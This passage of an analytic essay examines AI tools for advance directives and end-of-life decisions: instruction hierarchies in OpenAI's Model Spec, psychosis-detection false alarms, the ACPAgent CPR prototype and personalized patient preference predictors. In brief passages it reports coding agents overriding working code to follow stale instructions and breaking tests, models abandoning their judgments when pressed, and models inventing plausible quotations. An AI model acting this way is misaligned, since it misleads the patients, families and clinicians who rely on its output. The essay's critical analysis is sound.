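Daniel's refusals are harder to build than the note to Miriam. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and last some defaults that context alone can override. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier.

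Daniel is a user both when he writes his instructions in March and when he orders the chatbot to delete them in October. Under the rule that a user's later message corrects an earlier one, the chatbot should follow the October message. This rule is right for nearly everybody, because a person who asks for a summary in French and then says "actually, German" wants German. But it makes no exception for someone who said beforehand that certain corrections shouldn't count.

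The long gap of seven months also works against him, because the model should consider how much time has passed when it is unclear whether earlier context still matters. If a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was left out. An old instruction could be lost that way without anybody revoking it, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

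OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, adding a section on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). But Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged." He also reports that a model should use what it knows of a user's history without letting it override the details of the current request. So if the software stores Daniel's instructions as a memory, they may affect its tone while it helps him with the loan.

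The new version discusses people who might regret what they ask for, using the example of an angry email. The model can raise the likely regret and help the user think it over. But it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made, because a model that privately works out what somebody "really" wants may become paternalistic.

That is a good reason, but it doesn't apply to Daniel. His chatbot would not be predicting anything, because he decided in writing, with a nurse beside him, how it should treat a request exactly like this one. OpenAI's worry about paternalism is therefore no reason to ignore his instructions, but the rule about later messages still sets them aside. Under the 2025 version, a model should also disregard an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. That phrase might help Daniel, because a note in his own words is decent evidence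 that the request for a warehouse loan is a mistake. But it is unclear whether a model would read the phrase that way, and Daniel needs to know in March.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It explains at length why it wants the behavior it describes, hoping that Claude will develop good values, and concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. A model that understands why Daniel wrote to himself might give his note more weight than a rule about order would. But the model would also be harder to predict, and a self-binding directive is of little use if its author can't tell whether the model will follow it.

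Engineers could more dependably put the instructions at a level that outranks the user. If a clinic ran its own app on one of these models, it could enter Daniel's text as a developer instruction, and his order to delete it would then fail under OpenAI's existing ranking. But the clinic would control the text, so Daniel would have to trust it to enter exactly what he wrote and to remove it promptly if he asked while he was well.

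A user can also persuade a language model to disregard its instructions, whatever their ranking. It would be safer to have the payment software, rather than the model, hold any purchase over £300 for three days, much as Medda and Gong keep consent in a record that their planner can't change. No arrangement stops Daniel from opening a different chatbot that has no information about Miriam.

An experiment with programming assistants shows that where an instruction is stored can strongly affect whether they follow it. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects, each with a stored instruction file that specified a different convention from the one in the existing code. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. About 90 percent of their choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out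 the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Wu's explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. The same ranking could harm Daniel in two ways. The model would drop his written instructions as soon as he typed an objection, however ill he was. But if the evidence that he was well came from a sleep tracker or a calendar full of pediatric appointments, the model would treat it as tool output and might follow the instructions anyway.

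In the experiment, adding one sentence to the user's own settings, saying that existing code takes precedence, raised the share of choices that followed the code from about 4 percent to 91 percent. Daniel's instructions should likewise state what takes precedence, for instance that his objections don't cancel the refusals during the 30 days but that word from his nurse does. Such a sentence may well work less reliably for him, because he might argue with the chatbot during a crisis, and nobody argued with the coding agents.

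### How often the alarm would be wrong

All of this assumes the chatbot can tell when Daniel is relapsing. *Detection of Induced Psychosis-Like Thinking in User–GenAI Interaction* tested two detectors built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The better one looked up similar examples before judging each statement. On 100 test items, it caught 89 percent of the delusional ones and raised no false alarms.

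The detector raised no false alarms, but the reported figures imply that only about 45 of the 100 test items were harmless. A detector that wrongly flags 6 percent of harmless statements would have about a one in sixteen chance of making no errors on 45 of them. The test therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, and when the trigger is rare, even a 1 percent rate could mean that a large share of alarms are false.

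The table shows this for 100,000 people over one week, and every rate in it is an assumption. The detector catches 89 percent of people who are ill, as in the test, and wrongly flags either 1 or 6 percent of people who are well. In the general public, 0.07 percent are ill in a given week, which is the figure the essay *We Build Around It* quotes for users showing signs of psychosis or mania. Among people like Daniel, who have written instructions because they relapse, the rate is 2 percent, or about one week a year.

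| Who is monitored | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1% | 62 | 999 | 6% |
| All users | 6% | 62 | 5,996 | 1% |
| People with instructions | 1% | 1,780 | 980 | 64% |
| People with instructions | 6% | 1,780 | 5,880 | 23% |

With the same detector and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an alarm about a random user is wrong about sixteen times in seventeen, while an alarm about somebody like Daniel is right nearly two times in three. This is a strong argument for having people opt in. People who opt in also tell the software what to look for, which should improve the detector, and they consent to it reading their messages for this purpose. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes work by researchers who have suggested building such filters into models for everybody, and who acknowledge that privacy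 could stand in the way.

Even at a false alarm rate of 1 percent a week, Daniel has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm during a healthy year, and at 6 percent he can expect three. If the chatbot only asks about his sleep each time, he may not mind. If it sends Miriam a note each time, she will probably stop ringing him by the second year, which is worse than never having had the arrangement. Human review would reduce the number of wrong notices, and OpenAI relies on it for Trusted Contact. But a reviewer who has never met Daniel doesn't know which things he mentions are real, such as the baby, and which are not, such as the radio presenters.

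Missed relapses are harder to count. Both detectors in the study underestimated how severe the delusional statements were, and the better detector did so more. Anyone who reserved the strongest response for the worst signs might therefore not get it when they needed it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also describes simulated conversations in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user expressed subtly, as a person in the first week of an episode may do. Kumari and Otermans advise against relying only on automated detection or on what users report about themselves. Daniel could also let his nurse and Miriam, who would notice the pianos, trigger the instructions.

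## Training an AI proxy for resuscitation decisions

Daniel could list his warning signs because he had been manic three times, but people who decide in advance about resuscitation have rarely been through it, and many don't know what it involves. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim and colleagues built a prototype called ACPAgent that lets people practice making these decisions. A user enters what matters to them and makes a decision for each of several imagined illnesses. After each decision, the program shows what an AI agent would have chosen for them. Fifteen people tried it in four workshops in Singapore and reported agreeing with the agent 86.7 percent of the time. Although that rate sounds promising for people who have nobody to speak for them, the details of the decisions are less encouraging.

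### How the prototype worked

The participants were between 41 and 68 years old, and most had experienced life-limiting illness themselves or in someone close to them. They first watched a short video on care planning and read an information sheet about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart a stopped heart with forceful chest compressions, electric shocks and help with breathing. According to the sheet, fewer than 17 percent of hospital patients who receive CPR survive to leave the hospital. Among frail older people in long-term care, CPR succeeds less than 2 percent of the time.

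Each participant then chose the daily activities that mattered most to them, such as exercise or time with loved ones, and picked from seven goals of care, including avoiding suffering, prolonging life and not being a burden. They also rated, on two scales from 1 to 10, how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost.

Five scenarios followed. In the first, the participant has a treatable illness. In the second, they have incurable cancer but feel fairly well and have a year or two to live. In the third, they are bedbound after chemotherapy, and in the fourth, they are in a nursing home with mounting costs. In the last, they are barely conscious with weeks to live, and their relatives disagree about CPR.

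For each scenario, the participant chose for or against CPR and gave a reason before seeing the agent's answer. The program then sent GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a prompt with the participant's preferences, the scenario, and the participant's choice, reasons and comments from the previous round. The prompt did not include the choice the participant had just made. The model returned up to 300 words in four parts: its thinking, a decision beginning "I think you would choose", its reasons, and a plain yes or no.

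Participants then recorded whether this answer matched their own view and what else the agent should consider. They could change their preferences before the next scenario, and nine of the 15 did so at least once. They could not reply to the agent or edit its reasoning.

Sim and colleagues call this process training, but the participants' corrections changed only the text of the next prompt, not GPT-4o itself. Each comment lasted one round because the program passed on only the most recent inputs, even though the prompt described the model as having long-term memory.

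### What the 86.7 percent rests on

The 15 participants made 75 decisions, and the 86.7 percent figure represents the 65 in which they said, after reading the agent's answer, that it matched their view. Sim and colleagues also published each participant's original choices next to the agent's, and the two matched in only 56 decisions, or 74.7 percent. In nine others, the agent recommended the opposite of the participant's original choice, and the participant then agreed with the agent. In the remaining ten, the participant still disagreed.

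The table uses those published choices to compare the agent with two simple rules. One gives everyone the majority's answer to each scenario. The other repeats each person's choice from the previous scenario. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the participant's original choice.

| Scenario | Participants choosing CPR | Agent recommending CPR | Agent wrong | Majority answer wrong | Previous answer wrong |
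|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treatable illness | 12 | 13 | 3 | 3 | n/a |
| 2. Incurable cancer | 8 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 3. Bedbound | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 4. Nursing home | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5. Weeks to live | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The majority rule matches 53 of the 75 decisions, only three fewer than the agent, without using anyone's values. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because nobody could have known the majority's answers beforehand, and the vote in the second scenario was only eight to seven.

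Repeating the participant's previous answer requires no such knowledge. Over the last four scenarios, that rule matches 43 of 60 decisions, and the agent matched 44. The scores are close because in 57 of the 60 cases the agent recommended whatever the participant had chosen in the previous scenario. For example, six people wanted CPR in the nursing home scenario, and the agent recommended it to the same six in the scenario where they had weeks to live, although three of them no longer wanted it. Participants changed their answer from one scenario to the next 17 times, and the agent missed 15 of those changes.

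The prompt probably encouraged this, because it told the model to use past decisions. In a sample answer that Sim and colleagues provide, the model cites the user's earlier refusal of CPR as a reason to expect another.

Missing these changes is a serious weakness because a proxy is most useful when circumstances have changed. If Nora's answer were the same in every illness, she could write it on a card. In 13 of the 19 mismatches, the agent recommended CPR for someone who had refused it, which could lead to broken ribs and time on a ventilator. In the other six, it recommended against CPR for someone who wanted it, and following that advice would remove their only chance of survival.

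The agent had just received the participant's answer to a similar question, which is more help than most relatives get. This makes it hard to compare the agent's 74.7 percent with the record of human proxies, who get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases.

Sim and colleagues built the prototype to see how people would respond to such an agent, so calling the workshops a failed accuracy test would be unfair. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might account better for the change in circumstances. A better test would present the scenarios in random order, give the agent only the person's stated values, and check whether it did better than both simple rules.

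### Agreeing after the fact

Participants ended up agreeing with the agent in nine of the 19 cases where its answer contradicted theirs. One man's choices differed from the agent's in three of the five scenarios, but he reported agreeing with it in four, so he must have accepted two answers that contradicted his own. He still thought decisions about life support were too painful to leave to a bot.

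Sim and colleagues did not expect this and took it as a sign that the agent had influenced people's positions. That influence could be good. One woman said she didn't know how to speak for herself and that the bot gave her words for what she was feeling. A clear explanation may have reminded others of something they cared about but had overlooked. But they may also have accepted a fluent argument because it was in front of them. The participants did not choose again after reading the agent's reasons, so some may have found the reasons sensible without changing their minds about CPR.

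People sometimes defend choices they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people online to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. They missed 91 percent of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected text. People seem to notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, they noticed 33 to 50 percent of swaps involving their moral and political views.

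ACPAgent's users knew when its choice differed from theirs, so the comparison is loose. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat "yes, that's what I want" as proof that the agent has understood someone. ACPAgent recorded each person's own choice first, and a real product should do the same. It could then ask again a week later without showing the agent's reasoning. If Nora changed her answer and gave the new one again a week later, her daughter would have better grounds for believing it.

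### What participants wanted it for

Some participants valued the agent mainly for what it could teach them. One said it felt as if the bot was training her to plan her care properly. Another, who often interprets for her mother at medical appointments, wanted to use it with her. Her mother could then record her own wishes, and the daughter wouldn't have to guess them. A woman who had seen relatives with heart and lung disease wanted it to describe the suffering and the odds in each scenario. She said that without those details she would just ask for CPR, assuming she would return to normal.

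However, people learn little from an agent that mostly repeats their previous answers. One man complained that the agent was too agreeable and should have challenged him. The table of decisions shows that he chose CPR in all five scenarios and the agent agreed every time.

Others wanted an agent with the authority to speak for them. One man said his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. Several hoped that an agent could stand up to relatives or spare them guilt. One widow chose CPR in four of the five scenarios because she knew it rarely works and wanted her children to know they had tried. An agent given only her choices might infer that she wanted to live as long as possible and ask for months of treatment she had never wanted.

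A third group would accept a capable agent only if a human approved its decisions. One woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but still wanted a witness to the process. Another participant trusted only doctors, and a third expected doctors to consult the family whatever the agent recommended. Requiring human approval is a problem for the six of the 15 participants who could not name a suitable person to give it.

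Sim and colleagues favor a role between tool and proxy, which they call an advocate. The advocate would present and defend the person's recorded wishes, while others made the decision. They think such an advocate could be feasible within five to ten years, whereas a legal proxy would need new law. The role is largely their own synthesis, since participants most often described either a decision aid or a proxy.

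Several participants liked the idea of a neutral party with no emotional stake in the outcome. But one said his trust would depend on who owned and ran the bot. A bot supplied by an insurer, for example, might argue for whatever costs less.

### Evolve, then stay fixed, then stop

In *Acts of Configuration*, Sim and colleagues report a later discussion with the same 15 people about the time after they lose capacity. The participants preferred an agent that would evolve while they had capacity, stay fixed afterwards and stop once its task was done. One man said he wanted the agent "to make my decision" rather than find the right one.

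The researchers' slides may have suggested part of this rule, because they showed a person with capacity, then without it, then dead. Not everyone was sure about it. One woman liked the idea of a "buddy" that would grow older with her but worried about what it might learn.

The rule suits someone who has a severe stroke and loses capacity all at once. Nora will lose it gradually, so her agent would have to stop learning about different matters at different times. Daniel's agent would have to start learning again once he recovers.

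Keeping the agent unchanged also preserves any influence it has already had on Nora. If it talked her into refusing CPR while she had capacity, that refusal would become part of the record it later upholds.

### What can stay fixed

The model itself probably won't last long enough. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 2026 as the shutdown date for the first version of GPT-4o. OpenAI will withdraw the remaining text versions from its standard service for developers on January 14, 2027, with three months' notice. The company usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, which is still much shorter than the course of dementia. When a model is shut down, the versions that customers have tuned on their own data stop working too. Some developers may be able to pay for continued access, and anyone can keep a model whose weights are downloadable, but somebody would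 have to maintain it for years after Nora no longer could.

A replacement model might respond differently to the same instructions. OpenAI advises developers to send typical requests to both models and compare the results before switching. The scenarios from Nora's practice decisions could serve as those requests. If the new model's answer to one differed from hers, her daughter should hear about it before the switch.

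Even an unchanged model can give a different answer when somebody argues with it. Wu also had AI models choose between two responses, then openly pressed them to change their choice. Among 13 models, the median model changed its choice 91.4 percent of the time. Those choices were the models' own judgments about chatbot answers, and models might stick to a patient's written refusal more firmly. Still, participants wanted an advocate for situations like this, when a distressed son insists that his mother would want everything done. This is another reason to keep Nora's wishes in a record outside the model, where the doctor can read them directly.

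### Letting in new facts

A fixed agent would be safe from drift, but its medical knowledge would become outdated. Two participants brought this up on their own, saying that a new drug could change what counts as "terminal" within a year or so. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight language models on medical questions, including 512 where the consensus had changed, and found that all eight relied on outdated knowledge.

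One solution is to keep the person's wishes fixed and supply the agent with current medical guidance. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use such updates. They collected 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations and gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0 percent of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9 percent into its own recommendations. Many of the omissions were minor, since 91.6 percent of its recommendations were clinically correct, but about one in twelve were not.

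When the researchers also told a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to prioritize the revised evidence, it kept less of the outdated advice and made fewer clinical errors, but the share of changes it fully incorporated did not rise significantly. Supplying new guidance therefore helps, but someone should still check how the agent uses it.

Better models may solve that problem, but the participants' rule has another. Suppose Nora writes that she doesn't want to go into hospital for pneumonia because it would mean two weeks on a noisy ward. Three years later, a new treatment needs only one night. An agent that repeats her words will tell the doctor she refuses. If the agent instead inferred that she would probably accept one night, that would be an example of the interpretive drift that participants feared.

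A reasonable compromise is for the agent to keep checking whether the reasons Nora recorded still hold. It would tell the doctor and Nora's daughter that Nora refused hospital, citing the length of the stay, and that the stay is now much shorter. They would then decide. The agent would be using new facts without changing Nora's instructions, although it would still have to judge which facts were relevant. If Nora had no daughter, the doctor would have to decide without anyone who knew her.

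### Knowing when to stop

Participants thought a care-planning agent's role should end once it had conveyed the person's wishes. That makes sense for a single decision about CPR, but Nora may go into hospital four times in her last two years. If the agent withdrew after the first admission, the next doctor could not consult it. It would be better to end its role after each decision and keep the record available for the next one.

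The participants also wanted one agent for medical, legal and personal affairs, so that nobody would have to repeat information during a crisis. Sim and colleagues found that they accepted closely related tasks, such as help with wills, but disagreed about which tasks were related. These tasks end at different times. Nora's wishes about CPR no longer matter after she dies, but her gas bills may keep arriving. Her money then belongs to her estate, so the agent should stop paying the bills and pass them to whoever is settling her affairs.

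## Predicting what a patient would have wanted from their data

ACPAgent depended on its users answering questions about five imagined illnesses. Most people never do anything like that. When they lose capacity, a relative or a doctor has to guess what they would have wanted, and some ethicists think a computer could predict this more accurately. The newest proposals would train a language model on the patient's emails, medical records and purchases. That could help people who never wrote a directive, but only if the predictions are good and it is right to let a prediction decide someone's treatment.

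### How well relatives guess

Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when a key decision about their treatment is due, according to Funer and Hempeler (2026) in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. The standard evidence on how well proxies decide for patients is a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. It covered studies in which patients chose treatments for imagined illnesses and their proxies tried to predict the choices. The proxies were wrong in about a third of cases (the accuracy figure usually quoted is 68 percent).

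Random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right, so 68 percent looks respectable, although supporters of prediction often call it barely better than chance. But chance is too low a standard. For example, giving everyone the most common answer did almost as well as ACPAgent. A proxy also can't be expected to reach 100 percent, because many patients change their own preferences. A fair test of any predictor should therefore include how well the most common answer would have done and how often people give the same answer when asked again.

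Relatives also find it distressing to decide for a patient, and many feel guilty or doubt that they chose correctly. A predictor no more accurate than they are might still be worth having if it eased some of that distress.

### Guessing from similar people

In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the population which treatments they would want in various medical situations, and record details such as their age, education and religion. They would then fit a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient who had never taken the survey lost capacity, the hospital would enter her characteristics and get an estimate of what she would want.

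*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient whom such a predictor might help. S is 26 and in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The predictor might indicate that most young women like her would not want it to continue.

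Rid and Wendler suggested three ways of using such an answer. The family and doctors could treat it as one more thing to discuss. They could follow it unless a proxy objected, but that wouldn't settle much for S, because somebody in her family will object to any answer. Or they could follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted her values, in which case her husband or her parents would have to argue that the statistical prediction didn't fit her.

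Critics objected to predicting a patient's wishes from population data, even when the prediction was accurate. Sharadin argued in 2018 that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than a correct guess. A 26-year-old woman, for example, has presumably never made a decision on the grounds that she is a 26-year-old woman. Patients may also care how others work out their preferences, and some would hate a hospital to infer theirs from their insurance status.

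### A model tuned on one person

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed the P4 partly to answer these critics. They would start with an ordinary language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on text by or about the patient. At each step, the software compares the model's prediction with what actually comes next in the text and adjusts the model slightly. The model gradually picks up the patient's vocabulary, her opinions and the reasons she tends to give. Engineers could give her medical questionnaires more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more often.

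The P4 could draw on many kinds of data, including emails, social media posts, browsing histories, treatment decisions in medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. While the patient still has capacity, she could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments or play games that make her trade one value against another. After she loses capacity, her relatives could add what they know. One version would combine the P4 with the older idea by starting with a model already trained on population surveys.

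The finished model would predict which treatment she would want and how she would want the decision made, including how much her family should be involved. It would also estimate how certain she was and how strongly she felt. Because language models can sound equally confident with or without good evidence, Earp and colleagues also wanted the P4 to report its own uncertainty.

As of 2024, nobody had built a personalized patient preference predictor (P4). The closest precedents were models fine-tuned on philosophers' writings, including one that convincingly imitated Daniel Dennett's answers to new questions. Few patients have published anything about treatments such as feeding tubes, so a P4 would have much less relevant text to learn from than the decades of published opinions available for Dennett.

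### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani argues that a P4 would be a poor choice whatever the patient had written. Her example is Alice, who left no directive. Alice is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash, and would be completely paralyzed if she survived.

Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a long, thoughtful chat that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could learn the same thing by reading the message. They would also see that it was recent and that she was serious. Fine-tuning discards that context, so the P4 would be unnecessary and less informative than the message.

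If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer, but it would have to rely on patterns in other people's writing. That would make it a population predictor presented as a personal one, and if it phrased the answer as Alice would have, her family might well believe it.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. For most of her life Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support from paralyzed people is a sin. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend, but she kept expressing the old view to her family. A model that learns from frequency would probably reproduce the view she stated most often. Giving extra weight to private messages wouldn't help, because both views appear in them.

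The argument is convincing for people who stated a clear view and for people who never addressed the subject. It is less convincing when the evidence is scattered across thousands of records. Nora may never have written about hospitals, but over twenty years she may have discharged herself early, put off operations and paid for nurses to visit her at home. None of these facts alone would establish what she wanted, and her daughter couldn't read all the records to notice the pattern. A model that found it would be useful, but experiments are needed to test whether models can.

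### Quoting the patient instead

Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a Patient Preference Retriever. A doctor types in a question, such as whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and little chance of recovery. The software looks for passages in Alice's data whose meaning is close to the question. It shows them word for word, with the date, the source and a link to the original, and sorts them into those for and against treatment. Her family and doctors decide what the passages together suggest she would have wanted.

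In the sample results, Alice wrote in a 2021 email to her sister that she wouldn't want to live "hooked up to machines." But in a message to her partner during an illness scare in 2020, she wrote that she didn't want to leave her children alone. If the search finds nothing, the family will know that, but they might wrongly conclude that she never expressed a view.

The retriever is easier to check than a P4, but it still interprets what it finds. The sample lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she might not want life support, although many donors would want every chance to survive. It also lists a remark that her faith matters to her as evidence that she would want treatment, but whether she would depends on what her faith teaches and whether she still accepts that teaching. It would be safer to show the passages without sorting them.

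Privacy is a bigger problem than with a P4, because the retriever displays the patient's actual messages. If Nora's daughter asked whether her mother would want surgery for a broken hip, the most relevant results might be messages about falls that Nora was hiding from her daughter. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. A narrower version, which guests on GeriPal discussed, would search only recordings of the patient's conversations with clinicians. It would find less, but the patient would at least have been talking about her health to someone whose job was to act on what she said.

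### What the P4's supporters say

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to all the published criticism they knew of. Their paper appeared a month before Marchegiani's, so it doesn't address her dilemma directly, but it covers several of the same points.

Sharadin's second objection is to the P4 itself. Changing the politeness or wording of a prompt can change a language model's answer, so it is unclear which answer counts as the prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that engineers can test many wordings and combine the results, and that wording affects people's answers too. Combining results is a reasonable plan, but someone still has to show that it makes the answers stable enough for a decision about life support.

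Others had warned that a fine-tuned model might default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that depends on how engineers do the fine-tuning. That may be true when the patient's data contain her view, but no method of fine-tuning can add a view that the data lack, so Marchegiani's objection still applies in that case.

Earp and colleagues also suggest that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which a patient called John told a friend that he would never want to live as the friend's father did after a stroke. But language models can invent plausible quotations, so somebody would have to find the email and read it. The P4 would then be doing the same job as the retriever, with an added risk of error.

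Battisti and other critics would rather use AI to help people write directives while they still can. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of promoting directives have achieved little, citing the review by Morrison and colleagues that found planning had no clear effect on care. They are right that many people will never write a directive. But the same review also counts against the P4, because a hospital that doesn't act on a patient's own statement may not act on a prediction either. A P4 that relied on questionnaires would also need patients to fill them in. The best part of the reply is a suggestion from the commentators Ballantyne and Style that the model could draft a directive for the patient to correct.

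Proponents of a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) are most convincing when they answer critics who demand certainty. No proxy can be certain what an unconscious patient would have chosen, and nobody can verify it afterwards. A P4 only has to improve on the alternatives, so the case for using one depends mostly on its accuracy.

### What the experiments found

Both sides cite the same result, from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again.

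The 85 percent in an earlier version of the study was the ratio of the model's accuracy to the participants' consistency over two weeks, as Earp and colleagues explain in their paper. Elsewhere in the paper, they call it accuracy and say that 85 percent would be much better than most human proxies achieve. The current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the model's accuracy as plain percentages. The last column below divides each of them by the participants' consistency, 79.5 percent.

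| Basis for the prediction | Answers correct | Relative to participants' consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and surveys, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone, with no information about the individual, would score 75 percent on the scale that produced the 85 percent result. The interviews improve on that by about ten percentage points. The 69.4 percent figure is very close to the 68 percent that human proxies achieve, but the two figures come from different questions, so we can't tell from them which method predicts better.

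The highest score came from a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Given only demographic details, that model scored 62.2 percent, so its top score depended on both the population data and the person's own account. This result favors the version of the P4 that starts from population surveys. It gives less support to a model tuned on a single patient's emails, which the study did not test.

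The interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games. Like the games, and unlike surveys, treatment decisions require the person to give something up.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found even less benefit from personal data. Models given rich information about an individual scored 0.748 for accuracy, and models given only demographic details scored 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629 on the same measure, so the absolute figures overstate how well the models did. This is close to what Marchegiani fears, since a family would see a model supposedly based on their relative that mostly described her demographic group.

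Tests on medical choices are rarer. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built the first working machine learning predictor. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic details, one used information that medical records would probably contain, and one added more about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' answers better than their partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent. This supports prediction, but it doesn't show that a language model could do as well from emails, since these models learned from survey answers.

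Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted another 20 with about 70 percent accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53 percent, barely better than chance. However, the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, and did not panic or change their minds as real patients can.

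A language model may not be the best tool for predicting what a patient would have wanted. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's moral choices and asked them to predict more. The examples barely improved the models' predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached up to 82 percent accuracy, which suggests that the examples contained enough information about the person but the language models didn't use it well.

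These results favor asking people questions over searching through their data, and the P4's developers seem to be moving in that direction. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project at the National University of Singapore to build a "patient co-pilot" that learns from structured scenarios. Its evidence so far is ACPAgent's 86.7 percent agreement, which counts answers that people accepted after reading them. The co-pilot could help people think, but it loses the main attraction of the original idea, which was helping patients who had never answered any questions.

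### When one mistake is worse than the other

Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reported that Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher at the University of Washington, was taking the first steps toward a pilot at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle of a system that predicts what patients would have wanted. It also reported that no hospital had yet put such a system into use.

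Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, points out that judging a system by overall accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. A patient dies if the system wrongly predicts that she would refuse resuscitation, whereas her doctors and family can still reconsider if it wrongly predicts that she would want it. He would therefore train the system to avoid the fatal mistake, even if it made more of the other kind.

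Suppose that wrongly withholding resuscitation is nine times as bad as wrongly attempting it, and that the patient would refuse it with probability *p*. The expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) for withholding and *p* for attempting, so withholding does less harm only if *p* is above 0.9. A predictor that is right 70 percent of the time may seldom give a probability that high, so following it would nearly always mean attempting resuscitation, which is already the hospital default when a patient's wishes are unknown.

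The factor of nine is invented, and patients would disagree about it. Someone who dreads months on a ventilator might consider an unwanted rescue the worse outcome. The number can't be derived from accuracy figures, so somebody has to choose it, preferably the patient.

Ahmad also worries about what the system would learn from past decisions. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. Some of that difference reflects what people want, and some reflects mistrust of hospitals. A model trained on records of these decisions would learn to predict by race. Forcing it to recommend these orders equally often for every group would remove that pattern but could override real differences in what people value. Ahmad therefore wants developers to find out why the groups differ before they correct anything.

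He calls another mistake the "frozen self" error, in which the system presents a patient's outdated values as current. A P4 might do this with Alice's faith. Dating each statement and letting people update their answers would reduce this error, but only until they lose capacity.

### Whether a prediction has authority

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Data can help only with the factual question, so even a perfect prediction would not establish that others should act on it.

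The moral claim is also not universal. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) explains that in Islamic law a guardian's duty is to protect the patient's welfare, not to reproduce the patient's judgment. The physician has independent duties, and complex cases require a jurist. For a family that accepts this, the judgment a P4 predicts wouldn't settle the matter.

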